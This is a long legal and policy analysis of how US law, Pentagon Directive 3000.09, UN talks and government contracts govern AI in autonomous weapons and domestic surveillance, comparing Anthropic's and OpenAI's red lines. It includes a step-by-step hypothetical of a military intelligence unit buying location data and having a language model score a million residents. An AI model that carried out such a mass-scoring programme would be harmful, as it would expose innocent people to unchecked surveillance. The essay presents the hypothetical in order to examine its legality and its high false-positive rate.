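For a weapon to be lawful, its users must be able to predict its effects well enough to make legal judgments about its use, though the weapon does not have to make those judgments itself. According to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, has warned that this is difficult with autonomous weapons because the person who launches one may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where.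 Lawfulness also depends on the setting. A munition that reliably recognises tanks might be lawful over an empty desert but unlawful over a town where families are sheltering beside the tanks.

The directive also requires a legal review before the military buys or modifies any autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. The review must cover all applicable domestic and international law, in particular the law of war. A preliminary legal review must be complete before the first senior review, and a full one before the second. Only Department lawyers carry out these legal reviews. Because a legal review looks at a weapon's intended use, it cannot settle whether a particular attack is lawful.

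The department now wants faster legal reviews of counter-drone weapons. A memorandum Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 says these reviews should take no more than ten days once the lawyers have the information they need, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Ten days may be enough for a jammer or a net gun, but it is less obviously enough for a weapon that chooses its own targets with a new AI model, because the lawyers need to understand how the model fails.

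### The UN talks

The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties, restricts mines and incendiary weapons and bans blinding lasers. It has no protocol on autonomous weapons, although governments have discussed one for more than a decade. Its seventh review conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, did not produce one. Governments gave a group of experts two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be binding, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026).

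The conference president said that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate" in the mandate, so the parties settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, and that a single country can block a new measure because the convention works by consensus.

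The ICRC said the conference had missed an opportunity. It wants a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and limits on the rest. Supporters of a treaty could try another forum. A month earlier, in a UN General Assembly committee, 163 states had backed a resolution that called for negotiations. But a treaty made without the main military powers would not bind them.

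US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans should take part in military decisions involving AI, and that advanced systems should not decide on major military operations by themselves. Bessent gave no details of a written agreement, a definition of "major" operations or a way to check compliance, according to Sky News Arabia's *تفاهم أميركي صيني.. هل يمنع الآلة من اتخاذ قرار القتل؟*. As announced, the understanding would not stop either country from building a drone that picks its own targets.

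### Four weapons and two tests

Anthropic's red line covers a narrower group of weapons than the directive does. Amodei's definition includes only weapons that take humans out of the loop "entirely", and the company's complaint refers to "lethal autonomous warfare without human oversight". The directive's category also includes weapons that a human supervises and can stop. But the directive only requires approval for the weapons it covers, whereas Anthropic rules out those in its group altogether, at least until the technology improves.

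Once the crew switches it on, a ship's automatic missile defence system detects incoming missiles and fires at them without waiting for an order. It is an autonomous weapon under the directive, but it does not need senior review if it defends a crewed ship against a sudden or mass attack, fires only at materiel targets, and lets the crew intervene before it does unacceptable damage.

Anthropic's red line would probably allow Claude to run such a system, since a sailor who can stop it provides some human oversight. If the crew could not intervene, the exemption would no longer apply and the directive would require senior review. Anthropic's ban would seem to apply too, even though the target is a missile. In the Lawfare column *The Situation*, Wittes (2026) advises Anthropic to refine its red lines and doubts that the company would really object to more fully autonomous defences against missiles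 and drones. He adds that it is unclear whether these defences are "lethal", because they aim at machines but falling debris regularly kills people.

**A loitering munition that selects targets in a set area.** A loitering munition is a small aircraft that circles until it finds a target, then dives into it and explodes. Suppose an officer draws a box on a map and launches one to destroy any rocket launcher of a certain model inside it. The directive treats this as an autonomous weapon because a model of launcher is a type of target, not a specific target group, so the weapon needs both senior reviews or a waiver. If the officer instead selected one battery of launchers that a reconnaissance drone had found, the weapon would be semi-autonomous and exempt from the reviews, unless it also had an autonomous mode. The box helps meet the requirement to keep attacks within the intended area, but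 it does not change the weapon's category.

It is less clear whether Anthropic's red line would allow the weapon. A human chose the area, the type of target and the moment of launch, so humans were arguably not "entirely" out of the loop. But nobody chose the launcher that the munition destroyed, and if nobody could call off the attack, it had no human oversight after launch. The better reading is that the red line forbids this weapon, because a ban on fully autonomous weapons that allowed it would mean very little. Amodei also said that "partially autonomous weapons, like those used today in Ukraine" are vital, but did not say where the boundary between partial and full autonomy lies.

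Suppose a commander types an order, and a language model such as Claude divides the work among fifty armed drones. If the commander has selected each target or specific group of targets, and the model only assigns drones, plans routes and times the attacks, the swarm is semi-autonomous. The directive would not require senior review, and Anthropic's red line would allow this use.

If the order is to clear a valley of enemy vehicles and the model decides which vehicles to attack, the swarm is autonomous under the directive. The department could still build it with senior approval, but that might be difficult to get. The directive requires that the weapon's technology be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel", and that testing include analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior". Both requirements are hard to meet with a language model. Anthropic's red line would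 forbid this swarm if no human could intervene. If an officer watched the swarm and could stop it, the directive would still class it as autonomous, but Anthropic's wording might allow it. That seems odd, because Anthropic's objection is that the models are unreliable, and an officer watching fifty drones at once may not notice a mistake in time.

**Software that ranks targets.** A program combines satellite images, intercepted signals and other data into a list of suggested targets. An officer approves or rejects each one within seconds, and a crew then strikes the approved targets with ordinary weapons. Both the directive and Anthropic's red line would allow this. The directive does not apply if the software is not part of a weapon system. If it is, the weapon is semi-autonomous, because the definition expressly allows a system to cue potential targets to an operator who selects which to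 attack. The directive sets no minimum time for that decision. Anthropic's ban does not apply because a person approves every attack.

Human approval is easiest to prove in this case but may be least meaningful. An officer without enough time or independent information can end up approving whatever the software suggests. People also tend to trust automated recommendations even when they are wrong (automation bias). The law of armed conflict is stricter here than the other two tests. An officer who approves a strike without checking anything may have failed to take feasible precautions, though proving it would require records of what the officer saw and how long the decision took.

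*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should include software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. The proposal would clearly help with the swarm, because the department could no longer treat the model that directs the drones as separate from the weapon. It would help less with a ranking tool that leaves the final choice to an officer, unless the definition also set a standard for what counts as a real choice.

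### Was the dispute about any real weapon?

In March 2026 Wittes argued that the disagreement between Anthropic and the department over weapons was "largely or entirely hypothetical". He wrote that the military did not use fully autonomous weapons without humans in the loop, and that it was unclear whether such weapons would pass a legal review. Anthropic was willing to help with research, so if it objected only to putting Claude in deployed weapons of a kind the military did not have, the two sides might not disagree about any actual case. He thought the surveillance limit was different because the department presumably already had uses in mind that Anthropic's policy would prevent.

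Wittes's claim is true only of weapons that meet Amodei's narrow definition. Automatic missile defences are autonomous weapons under the directive, and navies have used them for decades. But these defences don't need a language model, and there is no public evidence that the Pentagon had asked to put Claude in any weapon that selects its own targets.

One reply is that such weapons may already exist without being labeled fully autonomous. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* notes that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, and that only doctrine and policy make them semi-autonomous in use. The military could start using these weapons autonomously without developing anything new. The directive forbids commanders to do this without senior approval, but the department could change or waive that rule. Because the department discloses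 so little about its reviews, outsiders cannot be sure that it isn't already using fully autonomous weapons.

Another reply is that a contract also covers future uses, and the Pentagon's plans have moved quickly since March. In September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes together. According to a 30 November memorandum obtained by Vincent (2026) for *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, the command should be ready for initial operations by 1 October 2027. The Army's instructions call for faster fielding of "autonomous fires", meaning artillery and similar weapons, by the 2028 financial year, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The question is therefore less remote than it was in March, although none of this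 means that the new weapons will choose their own targets or use a commercial language model to do so.

If the argument is right, it also counts against both sides. The Pentagon would have lost nothing in the short term from an exception for a weapon that did not exist, and Anthropic would have lost equally little by dropping it. They were arguing about who would decide once such a weapon existed. Even then, the original agreement might not have been the relevant one, because it was due to expire in July 2027, about three months before the new command is supposed to start work.

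## How much AI-assisted domestic surveillance is lawful?

The limit on surveillance was less hypothetical than the one on weapons. Yank-Jacobs (2026) relays a report in The Atlantic that the Pentagon wanted Claude to analyse data that could include Americans' movements, card payments and search queries. Whether that would have been lawful depends on constitutional rulings, statutes, an executive order and Pentagon procedures. None of them defines "mass surveillance" or forbids it by name. Most regulate how the government gets information, but few regulate what it does with information it already has, which is the part of surveillance that AI changes most.

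### What counts as a search

The Fourth Amendment to the Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches. Officers looking for evidence of a crime generally need a warrant, which a judge may issue only if there is a fair probability of finding evidence and the warrant says what they may search. The amendment does not apply if the government gets information without a "search". To decide whether something is a search, courts since 1967 have asked whether the government intruded on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable.

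In the 1970s the Supreme Court left much of the information people give to companies outside this protection. It held in United States v. Miller (1976) that a customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in the cheques and deposit slips his bank kept, and in Smith v. Maryland (1979) that a telephone subscriber had none in the numbers he dialled. The Court reasoned that the customer had volunteered the information and took the risk that the company would pass it on. Read literally, this rule, known as the third-party doctrine, would cover most of what a smartphone records.

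Carpenter v. United States (2018) limited the third-party doctrine. Police had ordered a phone company to hand over a week of records of the cell sites a robbery suspect's phone had used. The Court held that this was a search, because the records were far more revealing than bank slips and nobody really chooses to share them. It did not decide whether obtaining records for a shorter period would also be a search. It also said it was not considering techniques involving foreign affairs or national security, the areas where Pentagon intelligence agencies do most of their work.

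The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026, dealt with the shorter periods. After a bank robbery in Virginia, police used a warrant to make Google identify phones within 150 metres of the bank. Google had logged each phone's position about every two minutes, to within about 20 metres. It supplied anonymous data on 19 users, then the wider movements of nine of them over two hours, then three names, including Okello Chatrie's. The government argued that two hours was too short to count as a search and that users had chosen to turn on the location logging. Six justices found that a search had taken place. The majority wrote that people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do". The Court left the appeals court to decide whether the warrant was valid, and argument there had resumed by September.

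In dissent, Justice Samuel Alito argued that a customer who lets Google use his location for advertising takes the same risk as the bank customer in Miller. He also thought legislatures should take the lead on new investigative methods. The law on location tracking in public places is still open to dispute. *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling* (Laperruque and Ringrose, 2026) notes that the majority distinguished an older case partly because police had followed a car only on public roads. Police might use that distinction to defend using number-plate readers, drones or face recognition at a protest.

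### Data the government buys

In both Carpenter and Chatrie, the government compelled a company to hand over data, but federal agencies also buy data. Resch's *Surveillance for Sale* describes two ways that a phone's location reaches the market. A data broker can pay the developer of a weather app or game to include code that reports the phone's position, sometimes even when the app is closed. Or the broker can join the automatic auctions for advertising space, in which an app may send the phone's advertising ID and coordinates to many potential buyers. Even the losing bidders can keep this information. Customs and Border Protection and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) have both bought phone-location data from the brokers Venntel and Babel Street.

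Agencies that buy private data reason that *Carpenter* applies only when the government forces a company to disclose data. Tokson (2024), in *Government Purchases of Private Data*, found that a few government bodies had concluded that the Fourth Amendment regulates these purchases, but most regarded buying as a valid way around it. No court appears to have directly decided the question.

Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026) calls agencies' warrantless purchase of personal data from brokers "entirely legal", which is more than the courts have said. It also quotes a campaigner who compares the practice to a police officer paying your landlord to get into your apartment. The comparison is imperfect, because a landlord has no right to let the police in, whereas a broker can usually claim that the user agreed to the sale. The dispute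 is about whether tapping "allow" on an app counts as agreement. Google had at least asked its users directly, and the U.S. Supreme Court still held that they had not shared their movements in any normal sense. Someone whose flashlight app sold his location knew even less. Laperruque and Ringrose draw this conclusion and add that it should not matter whether the government paid. They still expect agencies to find other arguments, such as ICE's claim that data tied to an advertising ID raises no constitutional concern, although the IDs can be traced back to people.

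Other laws restrict the sellers. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally stops phone companies and email providers from voluntarily giving customer records to the government, but it does not cover a broker that got similar data from an app. In May 2026 the Federal Trade Commission restricted sales of sensitive location data by one broker, Kochava, and six states have enacted bans, according to IBTimes UK's *Data Brokers Can Now Track You to an Abortion Clinic*. In June the Supreme Court backed fines on AT&T and Verizon for selling access to customers' locations, as Techdirt reported. These measures reduce the data available for sale but do not stop agencies from buying what remains. A bill that would require a warrant for such purchases has not become law.

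### The rules for intelligence agencies

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) generally requires intelligence agencies to get an order from a special court before they wiretap someone in the United States. The judge must find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent, such as a spy. The Act's definition of "electronic surveillance" covers intercepting communications and using monitoring devices. Buying data from a broker does not obviously involve either.

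Section 702, which Congress added to FISA in 2008, lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American providers without an order for each person. The FISA court approves the programme's rules once a year. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), a digest on the news site anoni.net, reports 349,823 targets in 2025. When a target writes to an American, the agencies also get the message, and the FBI can search the database for the American's messages without a warrant.

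Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026 because Congress did not renew it. Collection continues under the court's last annual approval, which runs until about 17 March 2027. The administration wants Congress to restore the section before the new Democratic majority arrives in January, possibly in the NDAA, but negotiators had not settled this by 18 November. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, has testified that the lapse has not substantially reduced collection, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* He worries that internet companies will stop complying.

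Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan issued in 1981, governs intelligence work that FISA does not cover, including most collection abroad. It requires no court approval. Agencies may collect, keep and share information about "United States persons" (mainly citizens, permanent residents and American companies) only in listed categories and under procedures that the attorney general has approved. The categories include publicly available information and foreign intelligence. Inside the country, agencies must use the least intrusive technique feasible. A president can amend the order without Congress.

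The Pentagon's version of those procedures, Manual 5240.01 (2016), applies to the department's intelligence components, including the National Security Agency (NSA). A component may deliberately collect information about Americans only if it reasonably believes it needs the information for an authorised intelligence mission, and it may not do so solely to monitor speech, protest or other protected activity. If the volume or sensitivity of the data is unusual, officials must consider whether the collection is justified. The department makes all of these decisions itself.

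The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the armed forces to enforce the law unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it. Courts mostly apply it when soldiers police directly, for example by searching or arresting people. A separate statute lets the military give the police information it gathers in normal operations. The Act therefore probably would not stop a military intelligence agency from drawing up a list of people for its own purposes, but it would stop troops from arresting them. The Act does not apply to the FBI or the Department of Homeland Security.

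### Ordinary words with special meanings

In 2013 James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, told a Senate committee that the NSA did not knowingly collect data on millions of Americans. Leaked documents soon showed that it was gathering their phone records in bulk. Astral Codex Ten attributes such answers to a private definition under which an agency "collects" data only when it searches the database. An older Pentagon regulation was somewhat similar. It treated electronic data as collected only after someone had processed it into intelligible form. The 2016 manual dropped that rule. A Pentagon component is now considered to have collected information when it receives it, even if it doesn't keep it, except when an employee only views a web page without copying or using it.

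"Incidental" collection means collecting information about Americans that an agency did not deliberately seek, however much it collects. If the government taps an undersea cable to find one terrorist group's messages and also picks up the messages of a million Americans, its collection of the Americans' messages is incidental.

FISA does not define "target". In practice an agency targets a foreigner under Section 702 by choosing a phone number or email address that the person uses. It may not choose a foreigner as a pretext for reading a particular American's messages. But corresponding with a target does not make an American a target, however many of that American's messages the agency holds.

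The Pentagon's manual counts information as "publicly available" if the public can get it "by subscription or purchase". A broker's file on a million people would qualify if any customer could buy it, even if the people in it had published nothing. In May 2024 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence told agencies to take extra care with sensitive commercial data, but it can withdraw that instruction.

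The official definitions closest to "mass surveillance" are of "bulk" collection or data. A 2022 executive order defined bulk collection as gathering large quantities of signals intelligence without specific identifiers or search terms. A Justice Department rule that limits sales of Americans' data to China and certain other countries counts location data on more than 1,000 American devices as bulk, but no such threshold applies when the American government buys the data.

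Without a definition of mass surveillance, an official can deny conducting it while describing the same programme that critics have in mind. Astral Codex Ten suggests that the government uses the phrase only for searching its databases en masse, which it denies doing, and uses milder words for building them. The missing definition also weakens the argument, set out in Dorf on Law, that "any lawful purpose" already excludes mass surveillance. That argument is right about wiretapping a whole city without a court order, but it is less certain about buying the city's location data.

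### Scoring a million residents

Suppose a Pentagon intelligence component wants to find people in an American city who may be secretly working for a foreign government. It first buys a year of location and advertising data on a million residents. Executive Order 12333 and Manual 5240.01 govern the purchase. Counterintelligence is an authorised mission, the data counts as publicly available, and its volume should lead officials to ask whether the purchase is justified. On the government's reading, the component needs no warrant. To require one, a court would have to extend Chatrie from compelled disclosure to purchases, and from police work to intelligence. AI does not change the rule at this stage, but it gives the component more reason to buy the data, because without AI nobody would have time to read it.

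Next, the component identifies the phones' owners. The file contains advertising IDs instead of names, but a phone kept at one house at night and at one office on weekdays usually belongs to one identifiable person. This step doesn't require a warrant either. Once the agency has a file it can look up by name, the Privacy Act of 1974 generally requires it to publish a notice that the system of records exists. Ordinary software can do the matching, so AI adds little to this step.

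The component then adds what the residents have posted publicly on social media. Courts do not recognise an expectation of privacy in what people publish, so the component again needs no warrant. The main obstacle is another part of the Privacy Act, which forbids agencies to keep records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, unless a statute authorises the records or they are pertinent to authorised law enforcement. The component would presumably argue that catching spies is law enforcement. AI makes a difference at this step because a model can read every post, in any language, and may be able to connect an anonymous account to a named person through details the person unintentionally reveals.

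Finally, the model reads each resident's file and scores the person from 0 to 100 for likely ties to the foreign government. The component again needs no warrant, and this step has the fewest rules. Courts have generally treated obtaining the information as the search, so they do not usually regard analysing it as a second search. That may be changing. In a ruling unsealed in January 2025, a federal judge in Brooklyn held that the FBI generally needed a warrant to look for an American's messages in data it already had under Section 702, though that data consisted of private communications. NSPM-11's surveillance clause would not stop an approved and otherwise lawful programme either.

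Scoring is also where AI saves the most money. An analyst who spent ten minutes on each of a million files would need about 167,000 hours, or more than 80 years of full-time work. At 10,000 words per file and two dollars per million words, a model would do the same job for about $20,000. The model can also infer things not recorded in the data, such as a person's religion from regular visits to one building, or an illness from regular visits to a clinic. The rule against monitoring people solely for protected activity would not prevent the model from treating attendance at a protest as one factor among several.

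The results would be poor evidence. If 100 of the million residents really were working for the foreign government, and the model caught 90 of them but wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else, it would flag about 10,000 people, fewer than 1% of them correctly. A score from this model could not by itself establish the "fair probability" that a warrant requires.

The component would need FISA orders to read the flagged residents' emails or tap their phones, and police would generally need warrants to get the residents' location records from phone companies. But officials would not need a court's permission to examine the purchased data on those 10,000 people more closely, watch them in public or, under the manual's rules on sharing, give some of their names to the FBI, and most of the people would never find out.

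If ICE ran the same project, the Privacy Act and the Fourth Amendment would apply, but ICE's own policies would apply instead of the Pentagon's manual.

### Did the law depend on surveillance being expensive?

A defender of existing law can point to the Supreme Court, which has extended the Fourth Amendment to new tracking technology three times since 2012, on the principle that people should keep the degree of privacy they had when the amendment was adopted. Lower courts are applying these precedents. In August a federal judge in Mississippi held that "tower dumps", in which police get records of every phone that connected to a particular tower, are always unconstitutional. The Justice Department moved to drop its appeal on 30 November, according to RadarOnline's *Trump's DOJ Backs Down Over Cellphone Surveillance of Thousands of Americans* (2026).

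Congress also ended the NSA's bulk collection of phone records in 2015, and in 2024 it wrote into law the FBI's internal approval rules for searching Section 702 data. The FBI counted 119,383 such searches for Americans in 2022 and 7,413 in 2025. Its director, Kash Patel, says that over 99% now comply with the rules and that the bureau audits all of them twice.

Those rules also apply whether a person or a model does the searching. Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, argued in 2005 that a computer sifting through data protects privacy rather than invading it, because no officer sees most of the material. It also seems odd for a rule to let an advertiser or a foreign intelligence service buy a file that American counterintelligence could not.

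The annual oversight figures may leave out some searches for Americans' messages. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* recounts press reports of a secret ruling in which the surveillance court criticised agencies for using filtering tools to retrieve Americans' messages without logging this as searching. Language models could increase the number of uncounted searches. The statute defines a "query" as the use of "one or more terms" to retrieve communications, and an analyst who told a model to read everything and report whatever looked suspicious might not have used a search term.

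Posner's argument is also weaker now that a model can give each of a million residents a score that an official can look up years later. Programs that sorted messages by keyword recorded no such assessment of the people they passed over.

The opposing view is that the law left analysis largely unregulated because, for most of its history, nobody could read all the data. Astral Codex Ten argues that this used to be the strongest protection against the misuse of bulk data. Officials could search a month of text messages for a dissident's name, but people could easily avoid naming him. An AI system could follow the meaning of the messages and give every citizen a "presumed loyalty" score. Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public* quotes a 12 November letter to Congress in which more than two dozen advocacy groups made a similar point, writing that AI was making it "cheaper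 and easier than ever" to compile and analyse Americans' data.

The Supreme Court has accepted much of this reasoning for tracking people's movements. In a 2012 case about a GPS device on a car, Alito wrote that following someone for a long time had been "difficult and costly and therefore rarely undertaken", so people could reasonably expect the police not to do it. The majority in Chatrie relied on that passage. But the Court has applied this reasoning only to how the government gets location data. It has not held that analysing lawfully obtained data becomes a search once the analysis is cheap enough.

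Astral Codex Ten's account is wrong in places. It says that location data is the main exception to the government's freedom to analyse whatever it buys, but the 2018 ruling it relies on did not concern purchases. It also treats the loyalty score as lawful today, but an agency that scored citizens this way would have trouble with the Privacy Act's ban on records of First Amendment activity, and a Pentagon component would also have trouble with its own manual. The harder problem is that the legal objections would be much weaker if an agency used the same data and model to score people for "foreign ties" or "insider risk".

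These limits also depend on someone discovering the surveillance. In Laird v. Tatum (1972) the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to the Army's monitoring of civilian political activity because the plaintiffs could not show that it had harmed them specifically. People who do not know that a model has scored them would find it even harder to sue. Police got the warrant in the Chatrie case in 2019, and courts were still considering its legality seven years later, even though a criminal case had brought it to light. Inspectors general and congressional committees can look into secret programmes, but one independent check weakened in January 2025, when President Trump dismissed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism programmes, leaving it without a quorum.

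The argument that existing law is an adequate safeguard is strongest for private communications, where agencies need court orders and keep at least some count of their searches. It is weakest for purchased data, where courts have not ruled, the Pentagon's own definition treats the data as public, and agencies need no approval from outside the government. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon cites some of these laws and policies as protection against domestic surveillance, so it has the same weakness unless its other terms go further.

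## What do government contracts let agencies do with a supplier's model?

A supplier that wants stricter limits than the law provides has to get them into its contract. It starts with an advantage under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which governs most federal purchases, because agencies normally accept the seller's standard licence for commercial software unless it conflicts with federal law or does not meet the government's needs. The Pentagon's supplement to the FAR has almost the same rule.

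Usage policies rarely conflict with federal law, because no statute stops an agency from agreeing not to use a product in a certain way. The licence terms that do conflict are usually ones such as a promise to cover the seller's legal losses, which could commit money that Congress has not appropriated. The exception for terms that don't meet the government's needs is much wider, because the agency decides what it needs. If it decides that it needs a model without restrictions, it can reject the seller's licence, and the seller can then refuse to sell.

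An agency can also override a usage policy in a signed contract if the schedule, the part that describes what the government is buying, contains a contrary term. When parts of a contract contradict each other, the FAR ranks the schedule first and the seller's licence well below it.

Some military AI work is done under "other transactions", a type of agreement that Congress created for research and prototypes. Anthropic's two-year award of July 2025 was one of these. Most of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) does not apply to them, so the two sides negotiate nearly all the terms, including how to handle a dispute.

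### What the White House and the Pentagon told buyers

The Office of Management and Budget issued two memoranda on AI in April 2025. M-25-21 sets conditions for "high-impact" uses of AI. M-25-22 covers buying AI and tells civilian agencies to avoid depending on one supplier, to favour American AI, and to stop suppliers from training public models on non-public government data without consent. In December 2025 the office added guidance under an executive order against buying models with "ideological biases or social agendas", according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). None of these documents told agencies to reject suppliers' usage policies.

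In his strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026, Hegseth directed the Department of War's under secretary for acquisition to write standard "any lawful use" language into AI contracts by 8 July. The memorandum was one of three that the Pentagon issued that day to speed up its adoption of AI, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026).

That instruction binds the department's buyers, not its suppliers. Under the standard commercial terms, both sides must agree to change a signed contract, so the department could remove Anthropic's restrictions only by persuading the company or threatening to take its business elsewhere. Agencies must generally publish a new procurement rule for comment if it would significantly affect contractors, although they can skip this in urgent cases. The department does not appear to have published a standard clause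 by early December. It may have missed the deadline, or it may be adding the language one contract at a time, as it did with OpenAI in February.

If contracts no longer include suppliers' limits, the department's own buying rules become more important. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, took an imaginary AI programme and an ordinary software programme through the planning stage of the Pentagon's main process for buying software. The process handled cybersecurity and step-by-step delivery well, but the controls specific to AI, including human oversight, were scattered across supplementary documents that programme offices had to interpret. Those documents are also the easiest to set aside, because Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board can waive requirements that are not in a statute.

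### The General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) runs contracts that agencies across the government can buy through. On 6 March 2026, a week after Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude, it proposed an AI clause for those contracts. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use a supplier's system "for any lawful Government purpose" during the contract. Under the proposal, the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". GSA planned to add the clause to all existing and new contracts in its Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of pre-negotiated deals, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026).

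The draft expressly exempted suppliers from having to retrain a model or change its weights, the numbers set during training. A supplier would have had to switch off any separate filter that blocked lawful requests on policy grounds, and could not have relied on its usage policy, because the clause overrode commercial terms. The effect on refusals learned in training is less clear. The draft seemed to forbid refusals based on company policy, even those built into the model, but it did not require the supplier to change the weights, which is the most thorough way to remove them.

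The draft also affected companies that had no contract with the government. A contractor that resold or built on another company's model was responsible for whether that company followed the clause, so an integrator offering Claude would in effect have promised that Claude would not refuse on policy grounds. But the parties could agree to revise the licence paragraph for a particular order, so an agency content with Anthropic's two limits could have kept them.

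After suppliers objected strongly, GSA extended the comment period and postponed the clause. Its revision of 17 June dropped the "any lawful" licence and the ban on refusals. The new licence covered only the purposes and scope of work in each contract or order, and only the commercially available features needed to fulfil it (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, welcomed the narrower licence.

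The revision was stricter in other respects. The parties could no longer adjust the terms of an order without the contracting officer's written authorisation. Suppliers also had to ensure that their models were truthful and free of "ideological dogmas", whereas the March draft had required only commercial efforts to do so. Pullin and colleagues advised contractors to record the government queries their models declined, in case an agency later treated a safety policy as bias.

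The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement noted in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that most affected contractors use or adapt models they do not own, and that they cannot force a model's developer to change its standard terms. The same problem applies to red lines. The coalition asked GSA to let the clause override commercial terms only where the security of government data was at stake.

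GSA issued the final clause on 28 September, and it took effect on 19 October. According to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), the clause still prevails over all commercial agreements, but its bias rules now require only "reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy and objectivity. The article's account of the changes since June does not mention any return of the "any lawful" licence. The clause applies to new GSA solicitations for products in which a language model is a "material feature" and handles government data directly, and officers may add it to older contracts. GSA adopted it as a "class deviation", which remains policy until the agency withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

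A supplier's red line can probably survive under the final clause, because the clause overrides only terms that conflict with it, and a ban on mass surveillance does not obviously conflict with rules about safeguarding data. But if the supplier signs an order whose description of the work includes analysing Americans' location records, the government can argue that its licence covers that analysis regardless of the usage policy. The supplier would have to object before accepting the order. Even if it kept its limit, the government could stop using the model at any time. The June draft had allowed the government to suspend use only until the supplier fixed a performance problem.

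### OpenAI's agreement, clause by clause

OpenAI has published the main language of its agreement with the Pentagon, but not the whole contract. It announced three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons systems, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit". The contract's wording is narrower than these red lines.

OpenAI's published contract text lets the department use the system for any lawful purpose, subject to the law, operational requirements and "well-established safety and oversight protocols". The first two conditions add nothing, because a lawful purpose already complies with the law and the department sets its own operational requirements. The protocols could be a real limit if they were OpenAI's, but the text does not specify whose they are. It also does not specify who decides whether a purpose is lawful. In practice the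 department's lawyers decide first, and a supplier that disagrees has to prove them wrong.

If a court found a use unlawful, the department would breach a term like this even if its lawyers had a respectable argument that the use was legal. *In re Arkansas*, written by a former CIA lawyer, overstates the point in arguing that a use that is only arguably illegal would not be a breach. But so few courts have ruled on national-security questions that the supplier would often struggle to prove its case. In one of the lawyer's examples, AI builds profiles of every undocumented immigrant from commercial databases and drones, and it is uncertain whether the Fourth Amendment would protect those people.

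The weapons clause bans the system from independently directing weapons only where law, regulation or department policy "requires human control". Directive 3000.09 instead calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", so the department could argue that the directive does not trigger the ban. The contract similarly bars the model from taking over other high-stakes decisions only where the same authorities require a human to approve them. In re Arkansas concludes that the weapons paragraph effectively achieves nothing. But the paragraph may turn a breach of Pentagon policy, normally a matter for the chain of command, into a breach of contract that OpenAI could complain about.

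The next sentence cites Directive 3000.09 "(dtd 25 January 2023)" and requires rigorous testing, in realistic environments, of any AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. The directive already requires this, so the sentence adds no new limit today, but the date might matter later. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* presents the contract as tied to the laws and policies in force at signing, so that later changes would not loosen it. Within days, *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) addressed whether a contract can do this.

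The wording only partly supports OpenAI. A contract can hold a party to an old version of a rule, commonly by naming a dated document, but here only the testing sentence includes a date. The ban on directing weapons refers to "law, regulation, or Department policy" with no date, and a court could infer that the parties knew how to specify a version and chose not to do so there. The government could also argue that the date in the testing sentence merely identifies the document. The difference has mattered more since June, when Trump ordered a revision of the directive. If a new version weakened the testing rules, OpenAI could still point to the 2023 text, but if it removed the human role in some class of weapon, the contractual ban would probably shrink with it. A contract could prevent this by stating that the rules in force at signing continue to apply between the parties even if the department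 later relaxes them.

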